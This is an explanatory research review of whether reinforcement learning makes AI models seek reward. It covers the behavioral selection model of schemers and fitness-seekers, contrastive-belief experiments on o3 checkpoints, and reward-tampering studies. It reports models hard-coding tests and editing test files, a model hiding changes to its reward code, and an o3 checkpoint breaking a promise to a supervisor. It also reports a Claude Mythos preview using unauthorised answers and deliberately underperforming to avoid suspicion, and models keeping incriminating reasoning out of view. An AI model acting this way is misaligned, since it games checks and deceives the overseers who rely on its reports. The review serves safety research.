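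The reward depended only on the final answer, and needless searches didn't lower it, so they don't show that the model was indifferent to reward. When the researchers added a penalty for each unnecessary search, the effect virtually disappeared.

Other differences make it risky to generalise from the games to language models. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports research in which language models trained to behave badly on one narrow task also behaved badly on unrelated ones, for instance by giving malicious advice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the possibility that models form expectations about how AIs behave from what people have written about dangerous AI, and then act accordingly. Nothing similar could have happened to an agent trained only on CoinRun.

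It may also be harder to change what a language model does by editing its internal representations. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reasoned in words about a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They could read from its internal activity whether it had the key, with 100 per cent accuracy before it reasoned and 89.5 per cent afterwards. But the edits they tried gave only limited control over its moves. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision was much more effective. Finding a representation of the goal in a model like this would not show that the representation guides the model's choices.

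The biggest difference is that the CoinRun agent probably had no concept of reward, whereas a language model can read about graders and predict what they will approve of. The agent's running past the coin is therefore very weak evidence about a system that has such a concept. If anything, the games give some reason for concern, because their agents often pursued a feature that had accompanied success throughout training. For a language model trained on many different tasks, the grader's approval is one such feature.

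## A method for predicting an AI's motives from what training selects

The game agents often pursued something other than what their training rewarded, so nobody can infer a motive from the reward alone. But a reward still makes some motives more likely than others to survive training, and a few researchers have tried to work out which ones.

Much of this work began with a comparison between training and evolution. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished the purpose for which a process shaped a system from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap is for keeping water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network may be like the bottle cap, or it may search through plans for the ones that score best by some standard of its own. That standard only has to agree with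 the reward in the situations that came up during training. Their biological example is people who decide not to have children, even though evolution selected for reproduction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison central to "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared the helpfulness of today's AIs to the human taste for sugar and fat, and said that their helpfulness probably won't carry over to the future.

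The argument is that training on reward need not produce a model that wants reward, just as selection for fitness produced people who execute adaptations rather than people who want fitness. This comparison can help predict what AIs will want only if evolution and training are alike in the relevant ways.

### Pope's objections to the comparison

Quintin Pope thinks they are not. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) divides any learning system into three levels.

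| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Network activity |

Natural selection changes the genome, and each person then learns most of their wants, whereas AI training changes the network's weights directly. Pope concludes that a modern person who loves ice cream is more like a new network, trained from scratch with the old code but different data, than like a trained network in an unfamiliar setting. She tried ice cream, her brain treated it as rewarding, and she came to want more. Pope therefore advises developers not to reward AIs for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, since many reward functions are learned and their creators don't know exactly which behaviour those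 functions reward.

Pope also points out that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have favoured a desire for it. Hubinger and colleagues had already noticed the same difficulty, since early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard. Pope is encouraged that an AI, by contrast, will have some concept of human values during training.

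For the same reason, a model is also more likely to want reward. Language models can know about reward, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions several frontier models that reasoned during training about what the grader would reward. Our ancestors were indifferent to fitness, but they had never heard of it, so their indifference is poor evidence that a model that knows about reward will be indifferent to it.

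Pope thinks that training almost never makes a system want the training objective. Language models predict text, but he sees no sign that they want to predict it well. Similarly, people's brains constantly learn to predict what they will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the view more predictable. He later conceded that this slightly overstated the case, because people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings.

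Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI's weights, and they think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Selection therefore had to find simple solutions, and making people genuinely friendly was simpler than encoding a complete guide to faking friendship. Gradient descent can store far more patterns, so they expect it to find other solutions.

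Some critics use the comparison to support the opposite conclusion. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased human fitness, which is what selection favoured. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to breeding animals for particular tasks instead of to wild evolution. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, AI systems themselves now provide much better evidence.

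The comparison shows that selection for one thing can produce agents who want another. It can't show how often this happens, because it relies on a single species whose history can be judged a success by its population size or a failure by its use of contraception. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more for it, calling it an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof".

### Following a motive through training

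A more useful approach is to ask which motives would make an AI behave in ways that training strengthens. Sober and Wilson reasoned similarly when they compared two motives that might make parents care for their children. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris turned the idea into a general method in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025).

Mallen and Shlegeris treat an AI's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does. One pattern might make Turner's robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. Reward increases a pattern's influence, which is how much it affects the robot's actions. A pattern counts as a motive for X if it favours actions that it believes will lead to X. This is a looser notion than wanting. They say they are only modelling behaviour, and they would count even a tendency to close every bracket in a piece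 of code as a motive.

They then draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. For an AI that writes code, the main path is roughly this:

actions → tests passed and approval won → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → whatever power can bring

Deployment is the period when people use the AI for real work. A pattern's "influence in deployment" is how much it affects the AI's behaviour during that period, not how much power it has over people.

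To assess a motive, one finds its object on the graph and works out what an AI with that motive would do. One then follows the arrows from those actions to see how much they add to the motive's own influence. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips many years from now has a reason to earn reward today, because otherwise training may replace its motive with another, and it would no longer make the paperclips.

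Sometimes the result depends on what the AI can do. Suppose it wants a high number in the file where the developers record its rewards. If it can't edit the file, it has to do well on its tasks, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, it will do that instead, and training won't strengthen the motive.

This method counts a motive as a candidate if it would have led to rewarded behaviour, whatever the agent would be aiming at. Unlike the fitness and reward inferences, it doesn't rely on the assumption that an agent aims at whatever shaped it.

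### Four motives for a coding agent

In Mallen and Shlegeris's main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the agent's work. To compare candidate motives, suppose that a task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and expects a wrong answer. Correct code passes nine tests, while code with a special exception for the faulty test passes all ten. Suppose also that the reward model gives 3 points for a candid summary of the work and 4 for a flattering one.

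| Motive | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| To do what the developers intended | Writes correct code and a candid summary | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| To get reward | Adds the exception and flatters | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| To have many paperclips in the distant future | The same, so that training preserves its motive | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| To pass every test and to please the reader | The same, for the sake of each result | 10 + 4 = 14 |

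The last three motives produce the same behaviour, so training on this task cannot favour one over another. If the average reward is 13, training will make that behaviour more likely and the intended behaviour less likely.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare this loosely to Bayesian updating, in which one starts with some odds and revises them in the light of evidence. For two motives, the comparison can be written as

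odds after training = odds before training × relative success in training.

Suppose the mixture of two narrow motives was initially 20 times as likely as the motive for reward. The mixture does as well as the motive for reward, so their relative success is 1 and the odds remain 20 to 1. A thousand more tasks of this kind would not change the odds.

Even the poor result for the intended motive depends on what the agent believes. Mallen and Shlegeris mention in a footnote that training might teach a well-meaning agent that its developers want it to hard-code answers, while leaving its motive unchanged. It would then score as well as agents with the other motives.

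The three motives that tie represent three families:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that being selected would later make possible, such as paperclips, so they want to be selected only as a means.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, which together lead to highly rewarded behaviour.

"Fitness" here means a pattern's success in gaining influence and has nothing to do with offspring.

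All three might cheat on the faulty test, but Mallen (2026) argues in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that they could behave very differently in deployment. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it once it had a good chance of succeeding. A kludge that cared about tests and pleasing people would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy.

### Three things a fitness-seeker might want

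The first family is itself varied. Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes wanting reward over an episode, wanting a high return on one action, and wanting continued influence. An episode is a set of actions that share a reward, such as all the steps in one coding task. The return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

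return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ the discount factor, as in Q-learning.

Suppose an agent in a two-step task can choose a first action that earns 4 now and 1 later, or one that earns 3 now and 5 later. If the discount factor γ is 1, the returns are 5 and 8, so an agent that wants a high return on its first action makes the same choice as one that wants the most reward over the episode. If γ is 0, the returns on the first action are 4 and 3, and the two agents choose differently. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case the two motives lead to the same behaviour.

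An agent that wants continued influence would give up reward to keep it. For example, developers might truthfully offer a high reward for doing something harmful to an agent that knows they will retrain any model that accepts. An agent that wanted only reward on the episode would accept if it believed the offer. One that wanted influence would refuse, and developers could easily mistake it for an agent with good motives.

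"It wants reward" is therefore one hypothesis within one of the three families, and much of the behaviour people cite as evidence for it fits the other two families equally well.

### Simplicity, starting dispositions and disuse

When selection favors several motives equally, Mallen and Shlegeris look for other considerations that might favor one over the others. They call these "implicit priors", and some are much better supported than others.

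One is simplicity, since a single motive that applies everywhere, such as wanting reward, may take up less of the network than dozens of narrow ones. Such a motive can also help on a new task for which the AI has no suitable habit, so training strengthens it across many tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising every text. The comparison gives only modest support, because models do both. One commenter cited research suggesting that larger models memorise a larger share of their training documents. Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough.

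Similar considerations favour other motives. Narrow habits are quicker to use than reasoning about reward, which favours kludges. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting to be selected, which might favour schemers. But a commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Without such an account, nobody knows how to weigh these arguments against each other.

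The AI's starting dispositions are a better guide. A language model starts reinforcement learning with expectations, learned from human writing, about how assistants, programmers and villains behave. Each update can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models never tried some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, and so finished training without them.

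Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports more direct evidence. Researchers at the company had found that training a model to cheat could also make it express a desire for world domination. When they explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the model no longer expressed this desire. Anthropic's explanation is that cheating on request doesn't imply that the assistant is malicious, much as a child who plays a bully in a school play isn't learning to bully. Whether or not this explanation is right, the way training on cheating affected the model's wider behaviour depended on what the model had been asked to do.

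Third, unused reasoning may fade away. A schemer must reason that reward is only a means to something else, and that it should stop pursuing reward if a better route to that goal appears. If no better route ever appears in training, this reasoning never improves the result. Mallen suggests that it might therefore disappear, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake.

This is the least well supported of the three, since it rests on an argument that no experiment supports. The rule for updating a policy also gives a reason to doubt it. The rule changes weights only to the extent that they affect the action taken, so it would neither strengthen nor weaken reasoning that made no difference to the action. Such reasoning might still disappear if later learning overwrote it, or if the developers penalised long reasoning or used a method that gradually shrinks all the weights. Mallen also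 notes that the argument applies to some fitness-seekers, because an agent that wants influence may never need to seek it except through reward.

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it wants reward as a means or as an end. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculated at length about what its testers wanted it to think, and these speculations could be interpreted in almost any way.

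### Toy models of when reward-seeking emerges

The simplicity argument implies that a wider variety of tasks should make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which an AI either reasons about reward on a given attempt or does not. If p is the probability that it does, its expected reward is

p × (reward with such reasoning) + (1 − p) × (reward without it).

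Suppose the probability p that the AI reasons about reward on a given attempt is 0.001, and that it earns 0.6 on average when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. Its expected reward is 0.0006 + 0.3996 = 0.4002. Reasoning about reward helps, but it is so rare that training has few chances to strengthen it. Meanwhile, the AI practises the task without such reasoning on 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If it soon learns to earn 0.6 that way too, reasoning about reward loses its advantage and p stops rising.

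An AI trained on many different tasks has to learn each ordinary skill more or less separately. If a habit of reasoning about reward carries over from one task to the next, every task helps to strengthen it, and it can become dominant before the ordinary skills catch up. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs to become dominant. In the simulations, each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the necessary number of tasks by about the same factor.

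The model explains how reward-seeking could emerge from a very unpromising start, but it assumes that reasoning about reward helps and that the habit transfers well. Both assumptions need testing in language models. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so generality alone doesn't single out reward. The model also can't distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers, because it counts an AI as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

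The starting point matters more in another mathematical model, from the research group Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026). In this model, the strategies an AI happens to try first can determine what it eventually learns, because early success leads to more practice. The two results are compatible, because varied training can rescue a rare strategy if it transfers widely but cannot help a strategy the AI never tries.

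### What the graph leaves out

Besides reward, testing affects which motives reach deployment, because developers retrain or discard models they dislike. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that this changes their ranking. An agent that always takes the highest reward might reveal its motive in a test, whereas one that wants to be deployed would try to look trustworthy. Another commenter asked what happens if an AI keeps learning after release. In reply, Mallen proposed choosing a moment during deployment and modelling everything that affects a pattern's influence up to then.

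Some training methods don't obviously select behaviour by reward. For example, developers train models on documents about the models' own character, or teach them a written specification of how to behave. One commenter considered this the most promising way to shape motives. Mallen replied that the graph could represent such methods too, though the selection process might be complicated.

The method's flexibility is also a weakness. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motive can describe any behaviour, since one can always propose a separate motive for each action in each situation. So some kludge will fit whatever an AI has done so far. A kludge is worth testing only if someone specifies its motives before seeing how the AI behaves in a new situation.

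The model's most serious omission is what may happen when a capable AI reflects on its own motives. Oliver Habryka raised this objection, and Mallen agreed, writing in a later clarification that reflection might be the main cause of what AIs want. Mallen also expects AIs to influence one another's motives once they can share memories and work together for long periods, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection alone doesn't explain.

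## Tests of whether language models act for reward

Language models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, for instance by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect instead of solving the problem. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. A model might write the same code because it wants the tests to pass, wants to look competent or wants reward, or simply from habit. Such behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model is after reward, although its common name, reward hacking, suggests this.

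Telling these explanations apart requires changing the consequences of passing the tests. For example, a model could learn that a set of tests no longer affects its reward.

| Why the model hard-codes answers | What it does once the tests stop counting |
|---|---|
| It wants reward | It turns to whatever does count |
| It wants the tests to pass | It carries on |
| It wants to look competent | It carries on if the user will see the results |
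| It has a habit | It carries on |

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the grader favours, so it differs from cheating. A model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skipped" cheats, but it may never consider the grader. A reward-seeker will behave well as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Turner's distinction between reward optimization and specification gaming

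Turner's 2022 essay predicted that trained agents would not primarily value reward. After reports of cheating, people asked him whether this prediction had been refuted. In a later essay, he recalls drafting an admission that it partly had, then deciding that the phrase "reward hacking" had misled him. A 2016 definition of the phrase covered both specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, and reward optimization, in which an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Such an AI might overwrite its reward function to always return the highest possible number, or search for whatever text its reward model scores highest.

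His earlier essay was about reward optimization, and he thinks that the cheating in current models is almost purely specification gaming.

This is a fair account of what he had predicted, but the categories overlap. Turner defines reward optimization by what the AI aims at and specification gaming by what it does, so a model that hard-codes answers for the sake of reward is doing both. He acknowledges that an AI could choose actions because they maximise reward without touching the reward mechanism, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. If so, he can't be sure that today's models are only gaming specifications.

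Turner has better evidence about tampering with the reward mechanism itself. In "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", a 2024 study from Anthropic, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, and finally gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Turner writes that the model changed this code in 8 of 33,000 trials. The study reported 45 cases in 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these the model also altered the tests to hide the change. Both rates are far below 1 per cent. A model that mainly wanted reward, and understood what the code did, should have changed it almost every time unless it feared the consequences. The result is good evidence that this model did not mainly want reward, but it is only weak evidence about models that pursue reward by pleasing a grader.

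#### The argument he withdrew

Turner no longer endorses one of his reasons for doubting that agents would seek reward. He had argued that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, so reward-seeking would probably have to appear early in training to become an agent's main aim. He thought an agent wouldn't know about reward that early. Similarly, people come to care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

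Language models don't fit this argument, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already thinks occasionally about how to earn reward, training can strengthen those thoughts. This is partly why Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks that a model might imitate the stereotype that smart AIs always pursue reward, and that developers could easily make a model prioritize reward by telling it to.

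#### What would prove him wrong

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He would accept that he was wrong if a credible published result showed a system that met three conditions:

1. When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across a variety of tasks.
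2. It developed this tendency through ordinary reinforcement learning, and nobody instructed it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

He also made a stricter prediction, which would fail only if there were also evidence that the system wasn't copying stories about misbehaving AIs. Getting the same result from a model that had not been trained on any text about AI would provide such evidence.

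The definition of a reward optimizer in his 2022 essay requires only the choice in the first condition, so the third condition makes the prediction harder to refute than that definition would suggest. Even if a model gave up completed tasks for reward in every experiment, the prediction would not be refuted as long as the model did not interfere with the reward mechanism.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

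Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a mention of reward in that reasoning does not show whether or why the model wants reward. Turner considers a model that writes, "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what AIs say about themselves in its training text. Or it may want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

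In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report asking a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy of the model saved towards the end of a stage of training) for a random odd number. The request included a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, and answered 4. This reasoning is harder to dismiss as careless wording because the model clearly took account of the grader, though it doesn't show why the grader's verdict mattered to the model.

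Models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning those beliefs. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late o3 checkpoint wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

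A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. A passage from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, quoted in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the model's awareness of graders as mostly a passive belief that someone would grade it. When the researchers suppressed the internal representations of this awareness, the model earned less reward, so the representations affected its behaviour. But the changes were mainly in style and presentation, and serious misbehaviour did not noticeably increase.

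A preview version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the score, and not the model's reasoning, would have underestimated its ability. The reasoning shows that the model wanted to avoid being caught, but it might have been protecting its reward, its chances of deployment or something else.

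### Training that strengthens reasoning about cheating

Training can also strengthen reasoning that was never rewarded. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) demonstrated this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the faulty one. They told it to pass the tests, even by adding such exceptions, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With these instructions, it cheated on 28 per cent of problems.

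They then built a training set of only honest solutions. They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones, used a language model to filter out any remaining cheating, and caught two or three more cases by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples without the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained this way cheated significantly more often than the baseline. When the researchers kept the original instructions in the training examples, training on honest solutions reduced cheating, as one would expect.

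The reasoning that came with the honest solutions seems to explain this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered a workaround, but then wrote a correct function.

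When a model writes its reasoning first, its output consists of both the reasoning and the answer, and

log p(reasoning and answer) = log p(reasoning) + log p(answer given that reasoning).

Training on honest solutions makes the model more likely to reason about cheating, but also more likely to answer honestly after such reasoning. Suppose that it originally considers cheating on 10 per cent of problems and goes ahead on half of those, so it cheats on 5 per cent overall. If training makes it consider cheating on 40 per cent of problems but go ahead on only a quarter of those, it will cheat on 10 per cent, twice as often as before, even though every solution in training was honest.

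This would also explain the results when the researchers trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated less, perhaps because they already cheated a lot and had more to learn from the honest endings. In every case, removing the instructions led to more cheating than keeping them.

The researchers did not train a model on the honest solutions alone, without the reasoning, an obvious gap that several readers pointed out in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. If cheating still increased with that training, the reasoning could not be the main cause. The researchers also trained the model to imitate selected examples rather than using reinforcement learning, and they think this process is almost certainly not why the most advanced models cheat.

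Another reader questioned Turner's view that the result supports his 2022 account, in which reward strengthens the computations that produced an action. Training favours whatever computation most easily produces the same text, which may not be the one that originally produced it. The experiment shows only the weaker claim that training on text about cheating encourages cheating.

Even the weaker claim shows that accurate grading does not guarantee good motives. It is also evidence against the idea that reasoning will fade if it never improves the result, at least when the model writes the reasoning out. But a model that has learned to think about passing tests may want only to pass them, so the experiment does not show that any model wanted reward.

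### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

A better way to find out whether a model acts for reward is to change what it believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too. Adams and Dickinson ran a similar test on rats by making one kind of food repulsive to them, but this changed how much the rats valued an outcome rather than what they believed about how to get it.

A test could simply tell the model in its prompt what the grader likes, but a capable model may not believe this or may recognise that it is being tested. When a prompt contrasted a grader's preferences with those of users, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred. A model would do this if it wanted to please the users, or if it wanted to please the people it suspected were really grading it.

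To get around this problem, researchers at Apollo Research, which studies deception and other risks in AI models, worked with OpenAI to change a model's beliefs before testing it. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and internal memos, that presented a false claim as fact. The documents described what various authorities preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't copy an example.

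The researchers first instilled a single belief, but the results were ambiguous. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about an invented European law requiring comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used them.

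The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops.

If the copies use comprehensions 90 per cent and 20 per cent of the time respectively, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model follows the users instead, and about zero if it ignores both.

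The researchers repeated this for two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when they occur. They compared four authorities: an automated grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and European law. About 4,600 documents conveyed each authority's preference on each choice. In one invented training manual, Europe's aviation safety agency required loops in all certified aviation software. European law served as a control because few models would have any reason to follow its preference on loops.

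#### Models whose aims the researchers knew

Before relying on this measure, the researchers tried it on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure was correct about which authority each version had learned to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in the grader's favour when users preferred the opposite.

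On three other sets of tasks, the measure still worked for two of the versions, but the user-pleasing one slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so they had to train the user-pleasing version against that tendency, and it seems to have learned its role less thoroughly. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing version chose users on 82 per cent of questions, whereas the grader-pleasing version chose the grader on 99 per cent. The explanation is plausible, and the user-pleasing version did favour users more than the original model had. But someone who didn't know how it had been trained would have misjudged its aims on most of the tasks.

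For a more independent check, Redwood Research provided two models that it had trained to cheat by rewarding code that passed tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. The table gives the average grader gap on short Python tasks, for comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

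The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so the models' greater willingness to adopt the grader's style suggests that they had learned something more general than a trick for passing tests. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference in the gaps. The Kimi figures are harder to interpret because another company made Kimi, so it has no obvious reason to care what OpenAI's leadership wants.

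#### Changes during o3's training

The researchers then applied the measure to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities, in a run without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three matters of style, the six pairs of authorities and the two directions of preference.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to authority in general, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was large on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on more realistic programming exercises.

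Style choices are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In a scenario called Broken Promises, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can then keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish, or break the promise and complete the task. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model broke its promise.

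| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages close to 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for the style choices the researchers preferred to compare log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale, the difference is about 1.90 − (−2.31) = 4.2 for the late checkpoint and about 0.7 for the early one, so the increase is large on either scale.

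The late checkpoint sometimes explained its choice. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, it wrote that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail unfinished work, so it made the promise and broke it. The difference between the two beliefs was also much larger for the late checkpoint in another scenario, where a model must falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences.

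These results rule out some explanations that remained open for the game agents. If the late checkpoint had only a habit of completing tasks, it should have broken its promise about equally often whatever it believed about the grader. If it cared mainly about what the leadership wanted, it should have done the opposite of what it did. The late checkpoint acted on a belief about the grader, which the CoinRun agent could not do.

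### Limits of the contrastive test

The o3 checkpoints were trained only for capabilities, so they do not show how a model behaves after safety training. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might teach a model that graders favour honesty without making it care about honesty. The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released publicly, did tend to favour what the grader would reward, so the tendency is probably not confined to unfinished models.

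Both sets of documents also made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before. The researchers suspect this is because the documents discussed honesty so much, rather than because of what they said about the grader. Since both sets discussed honesty, this can't easily explain the difference between the two copies, but it makes the individual percentages less reliable than the gap between them. Documents about a grader that rewards completion changed the late checkpoint's behaviour little, since it was breaking its promise about as often before. It may have assumed from the start that the grader rewarded completion.

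The researchers needed many attempts to find a reliable way of writing and using the documents. If someone applied the method to a new model and found no gap, they wouldn't know whether the model was indifferent to the grader or the documents had failed to persuade it. Even models that remember the invented facts when asked do not always use them during a task. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence of change during training comes from a single run.

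Future models may also notice that the documents contain false information. One of the researchers said in the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that models with a more coherent picture of the world might notice it, and that developers could probably train even current models to do so.

The most important limit on what these tests show about what models want is that the definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it only as a means. Both would break the promise if they thought the grader rewarded completion. To separate them, an experimenter would have to convince a model that the grader's approval no longer protected its other aims, and see whether it still sought approval. Nobody did this with o3. OpenAI similarly notes that when models reason about how people oversee them, it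 may be hard to establish that the reasoning reflects an end rather than a means.

One partial solution is to truthfully offer models reward for harmful behaviour. Redwood Research calls these offers honest tests and expects them, at least at first, to expose models that simply want reward. But the tests could miss models that want continued influence.

### How the results compare with Turner's conditions

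The copy of the late checkpoint that believed the grader rewarded honesty comes closest to meeting Turner's first condition. It kept its promise in 91 per cent of trials, giving up the tool it needed to complete the task. It therefore appears to have chosen approval over completing the task far more often than Turner's threshold of 70 per cent requires. But its documents had also made honesty more salient, so it may sometimes have kept the promise for that reason. Two honesty scenarios are also too few to count as a variety of tasks.

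The result probably meets the second condition, because the tendency grew during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and the invented documents changed what the model believed about graders without showing it how to respond. The result does not meet the third condition, because the model conformed to what it thought the grader wanted and did not tamper with the reward signal. The model deceived the supervisor, but the supervisor was not the grader.

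Turner's prediction therefore still holds, but partly because it concerns tampering. His 2022 claim that trained agents would not come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily" now looks weaker on "primarily", because in these tests beliefs about the grader often outweighed both the leadership's wishes and a promise. It is still unknown whether the late checkpoint valued the grader's approval intrinsically.

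The results support his claim that reward is not by definition what a trained agent wants. Both the early and the late checkpoint had undergone reinforcement learning, yet the early one was much less sensitive to what the grader rewarded. This difference would be hard to explain if training on reward were enough to make a model want reward.

### Measurements on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes measurements relevant to whether a model acts for reward. It defines "verbalized metagaming" as a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is narrower, because the model must also act on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. Oversight gaming is better evidence of reward-seeking because it includes the model's actions, but OpenAI can count it only when it finds the reasoning.

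That has become harder because Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. If Astra wrote less about graders than its predecessor, it may have cared less about them or kept more of its thinking out of view.

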